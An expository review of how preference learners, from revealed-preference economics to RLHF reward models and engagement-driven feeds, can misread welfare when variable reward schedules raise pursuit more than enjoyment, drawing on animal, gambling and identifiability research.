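# Inferring welfare from choices made under variable reward

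## What does a preference learner read in behaviour, and what does variable reward change?

Inferring welfare from choices means working out what is good for a person from what they do. Economists do this when they value a park by how far people travel to reach it, and a video site does it when it picks the next clip based on which clips a viewer finished. A *preference learner* is any system or analyst that infers what someone wants, or what is good for them, from evidence such as choices, clicks or reports.

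Suppose a woman checks a social feed forty times a day. Most checks turn up nothing she cares about, but a few turn up a message from a friend or a video that makes her laugh, and she cannot tell beforehand which ones will. A preference learner has to infer her welfare from a log of these checks. The same log could result if she gets a great deal out of the feed, or if the unpredictability keeps her reaching for the phone and ten checks would have left her just as content.

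### From choices to utilities

The traditional answer in economics is to take the forty checks at face value. *Revealed preference* is the assumption that what a person chooses shows what she prefers. If she could have had either of two things and took the first, she prefers the first. Paul Samuelson built a theory of consumer demand on this idea in 1938, because economists could observe purchases but not satisfaction. The theory requires choices to be consistent, so someone who buys apples when she could have afforded pears should not, on another day, buy pears when she could have afforded the apples. If her purchases pass a somewhat stronger version of this test, a utility function can account for all of them. It assigns a number to each option so that she always chooses the highest-numbered option within her budget. The mathematics does not show that these numbers measure how well her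 life goes.

Economists agreed to assume that last step. Camerer (2006), in *Wanting, Liking, and Learning*, traces the assumption to Vilfredo Pareto, who wanted to free economics from psychology and proposed assuming that people's tastes match their choices. Pareto limited this to repeated choices, where a buyer who takes home too much of a new food the first time corrects the error on later trips. A defender of revealed preference can reply that the woman, who checks forty times a day, must know by now what the feed gives her. The reply works only if repetition makes what she pursues match what she enjoys, and variable reward puts that in doubt.

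Real people are not perfectly consistent, so machine learning uses a looser version of the same idea. The *noisy-choice rule*, also known as Boltzmann rationality, gives a probability for each choice:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · u(a))

Here a is one of the person's options, P(a) is the probability that she picks it, u(a) is its utility to her, and exp is the exponential function. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each exp(β · u(a)) by the sum of these values over all the options gives the actual probabilities. The rationality parameter, β (beta), sets how closely her choices follow utility. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always picking the best option. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe this as the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and AI alignment.

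There are at least two ways to derive the formula. *LESS is More* (2020) starts from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's axiom that a person picks each option with probability equal to its share of the total desirability on offer. The formula follows if desirability is an exponential function of reward. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) assumes that a person does well enough on average without always doing best, and takes the probability distribution with the greatest entropy because it adds no further assumption about her. Assuming so little is a large part of the formula's appeal, but it also means that the formula can represent only how good an option is and how erratic the person is.

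With two options the rule is easy to run backwards. Suppose that there are fifty moments in the day when the woman has her phone to hand, and that at each of them she either checks the feed or leaves it alone. Then

u(check) − u(leave) = (1/β) · ln(P(check) / P(leave))

where ln is the natural logarithm. If she checks at forty of the fifty moments, the odds are 4 to 1 and, with β = 1, the difference in utility is ln 4, or about 1.39. The more often she checks, the more the learner takes checking to be worth to her. The choice β = 1 is a convention. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains, the usual form of the rule sets β to 1, and an analyst who wants to estimate it needs some reward already known, because choices alone do not pin it down.

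### Engagement and comparisons as training data

The rule is most explicit in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method by which developers train language models on people's judgements. Annotators see two responses to a prompt and pick the one they think is better. Developers then train a reward model to score each response so that the difference between two scores predicts which response annotators pick. This is the noisy-choice rule with two options, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that a single fixed β treats every departure from an annotator's true preference as uniform random noise. Random noise averages out over many comparisons, but if a bias pushes most annotators in the same direction, the reward model learns it as though it were preference.

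Recommender systems often keep the assumption without using the formula. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that many papers in the field treat recommendation as the problem of showing people the items they are most likely to engage with, presuming that these are the items they find most rewarding. According to one explanation recounted in *Agentic AI* (2026), the measure of engagement moved from clicks to watch time because clicks had rewarded misleading thumbnails and titles, and watch time was a better sign that a video was worth finishing. Dwell time, completion, shares and comments came later. *FlexRec* (2026) uses the ratio of watch time to video length as the score for a short video's relevance to a user. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) uses "revealed preferences" to mean a table of ratings that platforms usually infer from watch time, views, likes and comments.

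A working feed combines many such signals. The social network X ranks posts by a weighted combination of predicted engagements, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, a trade-press account of the code, lists fifteen of them. Most are positive, including likes, replies, shares, profile clicks and dwell time. Others, such as blocking or muting an author, give the learner some evidence that a person disliked what she saw. The learner has much less evidence when she opened the app, found nothing and closed it again, because people don't block or mute an author for that.

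Platform engineers know that engagement is an imperfect measure. In *Mend the Measurement Gap*, Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) note that someone may watch a video to the end out of enjoyment, passivity or inattention. Their model for YouTube Shorts, the short-video feed, predicts watching, likes, dislikes and survey answers from the video's length, the user's general habits and the context of the session. It then treats whatever these factors don't explain as evidence of value. In live tests, the model raised the platform's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%, which is good evidence that some of the error in raw engagement can be removed. But the corrections apply to single videos, and the influences that Chang and colleagues list for removal don't include the pattern in which good videos arrive among dull ones.

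### Fixed and variable schedules

Psychologists who study learning call that pattern a *reward schedule*, meaning the rule that decides when an action or cue is followed by reward. Under a fixed schedule, a person can know when the reward will come, as with a café stamp card that gives a free coffee after every ten purchases. A slot machine uses a variable schedule. The number of plays between payouts changes, so she can't predict which play will pay out. Both kinds of schedule can give the same amount of reward on average. If the café replaced its cards with a one-in-ten chance of a free coffee on each purchase, it would give away as many coffees in the long run, and any change in how often people came would be due to the pattern and how they interpreted it.

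A reward schedule can also depend on time rather than on the number of attempts. A friend's message arrives when the friend sends it, so checking more often only means finding it sooner. Each pull of a slot machine, by contrast, is a new chance to win, so more pulls bring more wins (and more losses). Social feeds mix the two, since refreshing may bring up a new video at any moment, but messages arrive only when someone sends them. The woman with forty checks could therefore halve the checks she makes to look for messages without missing any.

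The *schedule effect* is the part of pursuit that comes from the pattern of reward rather than from how much the person values the reward. Explaining how it affects a preference learner's conclusions requires a more precise definition of "utility" than the noisy-choice rule provides.

### Four kinds of utility, and wanting without liking

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes several kinds of utility that economists had treated as one. *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome has in a choice, which an observer infers from the choice itself. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad the experience feels while it lasts. *Remembered utility* is how good or bad the person later judges it to have been, and *predicted utility* is how good or bad she expects it to be. In the feed example, the forty checks are evidence of decision utility. Her mood during each check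 is experienced utility, her judgement at bedtime of an evening's scrolling is remembered utility, and her expectation of how the next check will feel is predicted utility.

Kahneman and colleagues illustrate the difference between decision utility and experienced utility with a man who has profound amnesia and owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so his decision utilities for the toasters are equal even though his experienced utilities are far apart. People with ordinary memories can make similar mistakes. In one experiment they describe, 32 people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, and in another trial did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and some extra. When asked which trial to repeat, 69 percent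 chose the longer one, apparently because it ended less badly and so left a better memory. Pareto's buyer also learns from memories of his experience, so he can make the same kind of mistake.

In the cold-water experiment, people chose what they remembered as less bad. Berridge and Aldridge (2008), in *Decision Utility, the Brain, and Pursuit of Hedonic Goals*, argue that decision utility can also diverge from predicted utility, so that someone pursues a thing she does not expect to enjoy. They attribute this to *incentive salience*, or "wanting", which is the motivational pull that a reward or its cue exerts at a given moment. "Liking" is the pleasure the reward gives when it comes. "Wanting" is not the same as a considered desire, and it can operate without the person being aware of it. If the woman checks the feed because she wrongly expects something good, showing her how rarely she finds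 anything good might help. But if the sight of the phone triggers "wanting" regardless of what she expects, she could know the odds perfectly and check anyway.

Berridge and Aldridge discuss a patient from the 1960s, known as B-19, who repeatedly pressed a button to stimulate an electrode in his brain and protested when the doctors took the button away. The original report describes feelings of pleasure. Berridge and Aldridge doubt this because none of the published accounts quotes the patient saying that the stimulation felt good, and they take the case to be one of "wanting" with little "liking". They also call human records of this kind sparse and crude, which is fair. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out a rival to the division between wanting and liking, the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls's theory that the same goal value produces both the work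 an animal does for a reward and the feeling when the reward arrives. Whichever theory is right, a preference learner has trouble inferring welfare whenever someone pursues a reward more without enjoying it more.

### Where the noisy-choice rule goes wrong

Suppose that the woman would check at ten of her fifty moments if the feed's rewards came on a regular schedule, and that she checks at forty now that they come unpredictably. Suppose also that the average difference between how she feels when she checks and how she would have felt leaving the phone alone is the same under both schedules. With β = 1, the rule gives checking a utility of −1.39 relative to leaving the phone alone under the regular schedule and +1.39 under the variable one. The inferred utility of checking is 2.77 higher under the variable schedule, even though checking makes the same average difference to how she feels.

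Let e be the difference in experienced utility between checking the phone and leaving it alone, and let s be the schedule effect. Her decisions follow e + s. The rule's only term for influences that push her choices in a consistent direction is u, so the learner estimates her preference as u = e + s. If the learner treats this preference as welfare, it overstates the value of a check by s.

Changing β cannot explain the difference as noise here. If checking is truly the worse option by 1.39, she would check less than half the time at any positive β, but she checks 80 percent of the time. A change in β can explain a milder case. Suppose she would check at thirty moments under the regular schedule. An analyst who held her utilities fixed would have to raise β from 1 to about 3.4 to account for the forty under the variable schedule, and would reach the odd conclusion that unpredictable reward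 had made her a more rational chooser.

How much the error matters depends on the sign of e. If her ten checks under the regular schedule accurately reflected her experience, e is negative, and each of the thirty extra checks leaves her slightly worse off while the learner records a gain. If e is positive, the extra checks do her some good, and the learner is wrong only about the size of the benefit. She may also enjoy the suspense, in which case the variable schedule raises her experienced utility too, and the rule correctly counts at least part of the increase. How often pursuit and enjoyment diverge under uncertainty is a question for experiments on animals and people.

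A system that chooses what to show can also reinforce its own mistake. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes a loop in which behaviour becomes data, the data train the algorithm, the algorithm decides what people see, and what they see shapes their behaviour. A learner that mistakes an effect of the reward schedule for a preference may supply more of that schedule to satisfy the preference it inferred.

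### Prediction, welfare and permission

The noisy-choice rule can still predict behaviour well. A forecast of how many times the woman will open the app tomorrow should use decision utility, including the schedule effect, and would be worse without that effect. Lerman stresses that accurate prediction proves little else, since a system can perfectly predict what will hold people's attention, supply it, and still harm them.

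Measuring her experience does not by itself establish what is good for her. Kahneman and colleagues limit their analysis to cases where a separate value judgement has already picked out experienced utility as a relevant standard, and they do not think it is the relevant standard for everything people care about. The woman may want to keep up with her friends' news even though she doesn't enjoy checking for it. An analyst would miss that wish by measuring only her mood, and could not distinguish it from the effect of the reward schedule by counting only her checks.

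Even if a learner could show beyond doubt that thirty of the forty checks did her no good, that would not entitle it to ration them. Kahneman and colleagues say that their findings remove one argument against paternalism, that people generally know what is good for them, but leave two others, the value of freedom and the risk that those with coercive power will abuse it. Camerer saw room for a limited paternalism where wanting and liking diverge, but in 2006 he thought its basis in neuroscience flimsy and worried that special interests would capture it. A *discount*, meaning any reduction in how much a choice counts as evidence of welfare, concerns what is good for her, not what the system may do about it, so a learner can discount the thirty checks heavily and still open the feed every time she taps it.

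## Does uncertain reward raise pursuit more than enjoyment?

A learner that treats the woman's forty checks as a measure of her welfare makes a mistake only if unpredictability increases her checking more than it increases her enjoyment. There is plenty of evidence that unpredictability increases pursuit, most of it from rats. There is less evidence about enjoyment, and much of it comes from experiments that weren't about uncertain reward.

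### Rats and the half-reliable lever

In autoshaping, the standard procedure, a metal lever slides into a rat's cage for a few seconds, and straight afterwards food pellets drop into a dish, whatever the rat has done. Many rats still go to the lever and sniff, nibble and press it. Psychologists call these rats sign-trackers. Goal-trackers go to the dish and wait there, and some rats alternate between the two. Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026) explain in *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* that sign-trackers learn just as well as goal-trackers that the lever predicts food, so they aren't confused about where the food comes from. The lever itself has become attractive to them, which is why researchers use approach to it as a measure of "wanting".

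When the experimenter delivers food on only a random half of the trials, rats typically approach the lever more, and keep doing so for longer, than rats that get food every time, according to Heck and colleagues. A rat that cares about the lever only for the food should care less about it, because each appearance now brings half as much food on average. Other species also respond more to cues when the reward is uncertain, and *When cues take the wheel*, a review of cue-driven behaviour in several addictions, reports that greater uncertainty makes animals more likely to sign-track and to do so more intensely. Irregular gaps between trials also strengthen the response to the lever, which matters for a social feed because a friend's message can come at any time.

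When the cue is a light or a tone, which a rat can't get hold of, goal-trackers visit the food dish less under uncertainty. When the cue is a lever, a substantial share of rats shift towards sign-tracking instead. The extra pursuit is therefore directed at the cue, not at the place where the food arrives. For the woman, the cue might be the phone on the table or the red badge on the app's icon. A learner that counted her taps on the icon could detect a large effect of the reward schedule even if one that counted the minutes she spent reading friends' messages detected none.

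If rats work harder at an uncertain lever but would choose a reliable one when offered both, their effort is a poor guide even to their preferences. Heck and colleagues write that animals almost never prefer an uncertain reward to a certain one. But Anselme and Robinson (2013), in *What motivates gambling behavior?*, wrote that mammals and birds tend to prefer the uncertain option, sometimes even when it delivers a reward less often, and cited pigeons that preferred a 50 percent chance of food to a 75 percent chance. Patrick Anselme co-wrote both articles, and the two statements can't both hold as general rules. The evidence that animals approach uncertain cues more strongly is much firmer than the evidence about which reward they choose.

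### After the reward becomes reliable

Uncertain reward can continue to raise pursuit after the reward becomes more reliable. Robinson, Anselme and colleagues, in *Initial uncertainty in Pavlovian reward prediction persistently elevates incentive salience*, first gave rats an uncertain lever and then made it more reliable. The rats continued to approach it more strongly even as the chance of food rose towards 100 percent. Anselme and Robinson report that, in an experiment of this kind with adult rats, eight days of high uncertainty raised responding for at least twenty days, although the experimenters were gradually reducing the uncertainty. There was no such lasting change in rats that had certain food for the first eight days and high uncertainty only afterwards.

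The effect can also spread. Robinson and colleagues found that uncertainty made rats approach cues they would normally ignore because they were too far removed from the food or too risky. Heck and colleagues describe pigeons that pecked far more at an uncertain cue than at a predictable one, and kept pecking more after the experimenters replaced it with a new cue.

This makes it harder to measure the schedule effect in the woman's log. One test is to switch her to a regular schedule, with everything delivered at noon and six, and count her checks again. But if she resembles the rats, and the variable feed came first, she might still check twenty times a day in the weeks after the switch, instead of the ten in the earlier example. An analyst would then take twenty as her undistorted taste, when half of those checks are left over from the old schedule. Records from before she used the feed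 would give a cleaner baseline, though the platform is unlikely to have them. The rat experiments also don't show how long such an effect would last in a person.

A slow-fading expectation might explain some of this persistence, but the brain also seems to change. Zack, Featherstone and colleagues (2014), in *Chronic exposure to a gambling-like schedule of reward predictive stimuli*, found that long exposure to such a schedule can make rats more sensitive to amphetamine, a drug that raises dopamine. Repeated doses of amphetamine have a similar effect.

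### Measuring liking

Sniffing and pressing a lever are forms of pursuit. To measure liking, researchers watch the animal's face. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes how human infants lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and how apes, monkeys and rats react in similar ways. An experimenter can put a sweet liquid straight into a rat's mouth, so the rat's reaction doesn't depend on wanting the liquid enough to fetch it.

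Researchers used this method to see which reactions survived without dopamine. In some rats they destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum, two regions involved in reward. The rats never again ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own, but their faces reacted normally to sugar. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes the opposite case. The mice had a mutation that left them with a tenth of the usual dopamine transporter, the protein that clears dopamine away after its release. As a result, they had 70 percent more dopamine in the gaps between nerve cells. The researchers tested them on a runway with a sweet reward at the end, and separately recorded their facial reactions to sugar. They concluded that the extra dopamine raised "wanting" but not "liking".

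The argument that uncertain reward raises pursuit more than enjoyment in rats combines this work with the lever experiments. Sign-trackers release more dopamine when food is uncertain than when it is certain, and more dopamine raises "wanting" without raising "liking", so uncertainty should do the same. This is a reasonable inference, but in the mice a mutation raised the dopamine, not a reward schedule, and a schedule might change the pleasure of a reward by some route that doesn't involve dopamine. For example, a pellet might taste better after three empty trials. Counts of approach, nibbling and pecking can't settle whether this happens. A direct test would compare the facial reactions of rats that get sugar on half the trials with those of rats that get it every time.

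"Wanting" can change without "liking" in people too. Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which suppressing dopamine reduced how much people wanted rewards but not how much they liked them, and others in which Parkinson's patients, whose brains are short of dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes. They also describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for saline and another for a dose of cocaine too low to feel. The users said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

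Some evidence does link dopamine to pleasure. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the three fallacies of dopamine* (Linnet, 2013) cites work in which healthy volunteers who released more dopamine after taking a drug also reported more pleasure from it. But this is a correlation, and a drug that releases more dopamine in someone may also affect them more strongly in other ways. The experiments that lowered dopamine without reducing liking are better evidence about what dopamine does.

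### Uncertain cues and human attention

Much of the research on how people respond to uncertain cues measures where they look. In one common task, a participant sees a diamond among five circles and reports whether the line inside the diamond is vertical or horizontal. Quick, correct answers earn points. One of the circles is coloured, and its colour signals how much the trial is worth, for example 500 points or 10. Looking at the coloured circle only slows the participant down, but people look at it anyway, and more so when the colour signals a large reward.

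In the uncertain version, one colour means either 500 points or 10, with equal probability. Heck and colleagues review several studies in which this colour captured attention more than colours that predicted the reward exactly. The effect was strongest on the first eye movement, and it persisted when experimenters told participants that the colour predicted nothing. It faded after the first block of trials in one study but lasted in others. So the woman might know that a notification is usually dull and still find her eyes going to it.

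She may or may not then pick up the phone. Heck and colleagues also report an experiment that measured both how long people looked at cues and how strongly the cues motivated them to act for a reward. People looked longest at moderately reliable cues, but more reliable cues motivated more action. In other work, weakening the link between a cue and its outcome reduced the cue's influence on later decisions. If that pattern is general, uncertainty makes people look at a cue more but act on it less, which counts against the premise because checking a phone is an action.

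This doesn't refute the idea, because these tests measure how a cue affects an action that the person has learned separately, whereas in the woman's case the payoff from checking is itself unpredictable. But Heck and colleagues acknowledge that studies of people have not yet shown the extra vigour that uncertainty produces in animals. No one has tested whether dopamine causes the effect on attention, either.

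### Dopamine and excitement in gamblers

Gambling is the closest human equivalent of a lever that is followed by a reward only half the time, and findings on dopamine in gamblers are mixed. Anselme and Robinson state that pathological gamblers release more dopamine than healthy people while gambling, and they cite scans by Linnet's group as part of the evidence. That same year, Linnet listed this claim as one of three fallacies about gambling disorder.

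During the scans, participants played a card game with two decks that offer large immediate wins but lose money in the long run, and two that offer smaller wins but make money overall. Eight gamblers and five healthy volunteers released dopamine in the ventral striatum, a region involved in anticipating reward, and the amounts did not differ between the groups. Gamblers who lost money did release more than volunteers who lost money, but only on the left side. Another team found more release in gamblers who were winning, but those gamblers had Parkinson's disease and played a game that always ended in an overall gain. With groups this small, it is hard to tell which differences between the findings are real.

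Linnet proposes that dopamine in gamblers responds to uncertainty itself. For a reward that arrives with probability p, a common measure of uncertainty is the variance, p(1 − p), which is zero when the outcome is certain and highest at p = 0.5. In monkeys, one component of dopamine activity also peaks at p = 0.5, and brain scans of healthy people guessing cards show a similar curve in the ventral striatum. In Linnet's research, a curve of this shape accounted for 53 percent of the variation in dopamine release among 18 gamblers, but the relationship was not statistically significant among the healthy volunteers.

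But p in that analysis was the share of a player's choices that came from the good decks. A player who drew equally from good and bad decks therefore counted as facing the greatest uncertainty, whatever the odds on each card. The result may reflect how gamblers played as much as how unpredictable their rewards were.

In the same research, a computer asked players after each round how exciting the game was, from 1 to 10. Gamblers gave higher ratings than volunteers, and gamblers who released more dopamine tended to find the game more exciting (a correlation of 0.52). If excitement is a kind of enjoyment, pursuit and enjoyment may rise together in these gamblers. But it may not be, since someone chasing losses can be excited and miserable at once. The ratings also can't isolate the effect of uncertainty, because players didn't rate a predictable game with the same average payout. An experiment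 could isolate it by giving people the same average reward for the same action on a fixed or a variable schedule, and recording how hard they worked and how much they enjoyed it.

### Enjoying not knowing

People do seem to enjoy some kinds of uncertainty. Anselme and Robinson note that people often describe gambling as a pleasant activity rather than a chance to make money. Pathological gamblers report euphoria like that of drug users, and some slot-machine players treat a win mainly as a way to play for longer. Anselme and Robinson also cite the game designer Greg Costikyan's example of tic-tac-toe, which children enjoy because they don't yet know that it has a best strategy, and find dull once they work it out.

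They add that a detective novel is just as dull for a reader who already knows who the murderer is. These are observations, not experiments, but the novel is a good comparison because the text is the same whether or not the reader knows the ending. Knowing it removes the suspense, which some people value for its own sake. The woman may feel similar suspense before each refresh.

Still, a novel can keep its readers guessing for days, whereas refreshing a feed or playing a gambling machine gives the answer almost at once. Manuali (2025), in *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media*, draws on Natasha Dow Schüll's research among machine gamblers, who sought an absorbed state of safety and certainty they called "the zone". It seems that these players faced uncertain payouts on every spin but kept coming back for a feeling that the machine reliably gave them. People can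 therefore enjoy gambling without enjoying the uncertainty, and an analyst who asked players only whether they had a good time could not tell whether they had enjoyed the uncertainty or something else.

### Why would uncertainty pull harder?

Incentive salience theory, which distinguishes "wanting" from "liking", does not by itself explain the lever experiments. Heck and colleagues argue that, under this theory, a cue's pull should be proportional to the reward it predicts, so a lever followed by reward half the time should attract rats less than a fully reliable one. Anselme (2025) suggests that the results could be explained if "wanting" directs an animal towards a cue and a separate component of motivation supplies extra energy when the reward is uncertain.

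The extra energy could come from stress. Heck and colleagues propose that an unreliable cue acts as a challenge, and that the body releases stress hormones in response, which mobilise effort and indirectly raise dopamine. They also discuss an explanation based on prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal expects and the one it gets. Dopamine responses to a reward normally fade as the animal learns to predict it, but it can't learn to predict a random reward, so the responses continue. The continuing errors may also prompt the animal to search for whatever would make the reward predictable.

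Anselme and Robinson give an evolutionary explanation for such persistence. Fruit trees bear no fruit for most of the year, and an animal that lost interest after every failed search would soon stop looking for food. On their account, motivation rises when an animal's predictions fail, and gambling exploits a tendency that once helped animals survive.

What a learner should infer about welfare depends on which explanation is right. If stress drives the woman's extra checks, the variable schedule may make each check less pleasant while making her check more often. If she is exploring, some checks may benefit her by teaching her when her friends usually write, although checking can't teach her to predict truly random rewards. Her enjoyment of each check should stay about the same, as the earlier calculation assumed, only if the extra checks come from plain "wanting".

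### From levers to feeds

Several authors have extended these findings to apps. Heck and colleagues cite work that compares infinite scrolling, unpredictable notifications and swipe-to-refresh to a variable-ratio schedule, the kind a slot machine uses. They suggest that such features might keep prediction errors high and weaken the effect of bad experiences. They present this argument cautiously, and it rests on the similarity between the app features and the schedule.

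Manuali develops the argument at length, using gambling and video games as the main examples, and argues that four features tend to make an activity more addictive: numerical scores, uncertain reward, a short wait for reward, and eye-catching lights or sounds. In a feed, it is uncertain both whether a reward will come and how large it will be. A refresh may bring nothing new, and a new post may be anything from an advertisement to news of a friend's wedding.

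A feed can have all four features at once, so heavy use of it doesn't show that uncertainty is responsible. To separate uncertainty from the other features, Manuali points to gacha games, in which players spend real or in-game money for a chance at a character or item. Some players find these games addictive. This is better evidence than a feed provides, but it concerns people who chose to play a game of chance. For some of the other features, Manuali takes the popularity of certain games as a sign that the feature motivates people. This has the same weakness as the preference learner's reasoning, since a popular game may simply be fun.

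Manuali's account relies on the theory of "incentive hope", which is that uncertainty makes people pursue a reward harder once they are in an uncertain situation, not that it makes them seek such situations out. If the theory is right, the woman's decision to open the app in the morning may be better evidence of what she values than her twentieth refresh of the evening.

In rats, the claim that uncertainty raises pursuit is about as secure as any finding in this field, and research on dopamine makes it reasonable to infer that enjoyment doesn't rise as much. For gamblers, Anselme and Robinson note that the more money pathological gamblers lose, the more they tend to persist, which is hard to explain if they play for the winnings. But many gamblers say that they enjoy playing, and the scans can't show how much of the persistence comes from uncertainty. The case is weakest for ordinary app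 users, where it rests mainly on an analogy with gambling and on experiments about where people look. There is good reason to suspect that the reward schedule contributes to the woman's forty checks, but no basis yet for estimating how much.

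## Can behaviour alone show that a schedule is distorting choice?

The best reason to trust the woman's forty checks as evidence of what she prefers is that she makes them every day. Pareto equated choice with preference only where repetition had corrected a person's errors. Economists have since revived this idea as the "discovered preference hypothesis", according to which rational-choice theory applies to people after they have learned what they like through trial, error and reflection. Camerer asks what economists should say about choices people make before they have learned this. Under variable reward, it is also unclear whether people ever do.

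### Does repetition correct the error?

Someone who checks their phone too often can't tell this from any single check, because an empty one might have turned up a message. The excess appears only in the average over many checks, whereas a shopper who buys too much bread can see it going stale.

She can still learn that average. If one check in ten turns up something good, a day of forty checks gives her an estimate with a standard error of about five percentage points, and a month of such days reduces it to about one. Variable reward delays her learning by weeks at most, provided that the odds stay the same and she keeps an accurate tally. A defender of Pareto could fairly say that most heavy users made enough checks to learn it long ago.

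But her tally may not be accurate. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who choose repeatedly among several options and sometimes mistake a failure for a success, more often when they already think highly of the option. In one set of 4,000 runs, users started out optimistic about an option that paid half the time, although another paid 80 percent of the time. In 1,824 of those runs, repetition strengthened the error, and over 1,000 rounds the user locked onto the worse option and became almost certain that it always paid. Because the researchers chose the users' bias, the simulation shows that repetition can fail to correct mistakes, but not how often this happens in people.

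Practice can also produce a habit that suits one set of options but misleads when the options change. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, a theoretical account of conditioning, describes experiments in which pigeons moved between two coloured keys that gave food at irregular intervals. In one pair, red delivered food about every 40 seconds and blue about every 20. In the other, green delivered food about every 40 seconds and yellow about every 80. Once the birds were well trained, the experimenters offered them new pairings. The birds spent four times as long on green as on red, although both had given food equally often. They even favoured green over blue by two to one, although blue had given food twice as often.

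The proposed explanation is that the birds had learned how long to stay at each key before trying the one paired with it. The key paired with green gave few rewards, so the birds stayed at green for a long time, and they kept to that timing when green was paired with a different key. An economist who read the test as revealed preference would rank the poorer schedule above the richer one. Similarly, the time the woman spends on her feed may partly reflect how dull the alternatives were when she formed the habit.

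Even an accurate tally helps only if it affects what she does, and "wanting" may not respond to it.

### Watching someone who is still learning

Suppose the woman is still correcting her errors. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from the choices of someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a film-goer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The observer never sees her rewards, and what the observer can infer about her preferences depends on how she learns.

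One of their models assumes only that she is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that her average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do well by guessing that her most recent choice is the best one, but can't work out how much better it is. The proof uses the example of someone who picks the same option every time. She may value only that option, or she may value all the options equally, and an observer can never tell which. If the woman reached for the feed at every opportunity, an observer could conclude that nothing else available was better, but not that she would miss the feed if it disappeared.

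The other model assumes that she applies the noisy-choice rule to her current estimate of each reward, and that her estimates approach the true rewards over time. How often she picks a worse option then shows how much worse it is, so the observer can invert the rule to recover all the rewards up to a constant. If she learns fast enough, the observer's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of choices.

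This is a much better result for a preference learner, but it assumes that the observer knows β and that her estimates end up right, which is Pareto's condition again. It also assumes that the same action always brings her the same reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave random rewards as an open question, so their guarantees don't cover variable reward. Even an observer who perfectly recovered e + s, the experienced value of a check plus the schedule effect, would not know how much of that sum was e.

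### One pattern of behaviour, many explanations

An analyst who could predict every choice the woman will ever make would still have a problem working out what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function, R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, p, which turns those values into behaviour. The woman's planner includes all of her good sense, habits and biases. The analyst observes her behaviour, p(R), and wants to know R.

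Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. So the woman may like checking and be good at getting what she likes. She may care about nothing and have a planner that makes her check forty times a day regardless. Or she may hate checking and systematically do the opposite of what she wants. All three explanations predict her behaviour equally well.

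In Camerer's example of the same ambiguity, a small child dies after swallowing poison. Revealed-preference theory can explain the death only by saying that the child mistook the poison for something safe or preferred to die. Everyone rejects the second explanation, but not because of anything in the child's behaviour.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The absurd explanations are very simple by this measure. A program for "she cares about nothing and acts like this" need only be slightly longer than a description of her behaviour, which every explanation has to contain in some form. Reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner also adds very little length, so "she likes checking and pursues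 it" is about as simple as "she hates checking and does the opposite of what she wants".

They argue that a sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. This is a conjecture, and their simplicity results hold only for programming languages in which certain basic operations are short. But reversing the signs requires so little of the language that the problem is hard to avoid, so an analyst can't tell from simplicity alone even whether checking is good or bad for her.

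They conclude that an analyst needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or what counts as reasonable, which observation can't supply. People make such assumptions constantly and often agree on them, as in the case of the child, so the result doesn't make inference hopeless. But anyone who claims to have found a schedule effect in behaviour has relied on such an assumption as well as on the behaviour. The woman's thirty extra checks under the variable schedule counted as a schedule effect only because the earlier example stipulated that she felt no better for them. Someone who thinks she enjoys the suspense can explain the checks just as well.

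### Rewards, beliefs and patience

Economists face a version of this problem in dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics that estimates preferences from sequences of decisions, such as when people buy and sell their cars. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the analyst has to recover the person's rewards, her beliefs about what each action will lead to, and how much she cares about later rewards compared with immediate ones. Her choices alone don't contain enough information for this. With two situations and two possible actions in each, there are nine unknowns, made up of four rewards, four beliefs and one measure of patience. The data supply only two numbers, the frequency of one action in each situation, and more data would only make those two numbers more precise.

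A perfect fit is therefore easy to get and proves little. Rawat and Rust point out that an analyst can always set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. For the woman, this gives the same difference in reward between checking her phone and leaving it alone as the noisy-choice rule did. The estimate reproduces her behaviour exactly, but it combines what she gets from a check now with what she expects to follow, so it can go wrong when the environment changes, such as when the feed starts delivering everything at noon and six.

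To infer more from behaviour, economists often assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and it is especially doubtful when rewards are variable. A woman who overestimates her chance of finding a good post will check her feed more often, and so will one who enjoys good posts more. An analyst who assumes that both know the odds will attribute all the extra checking to enjoyment.

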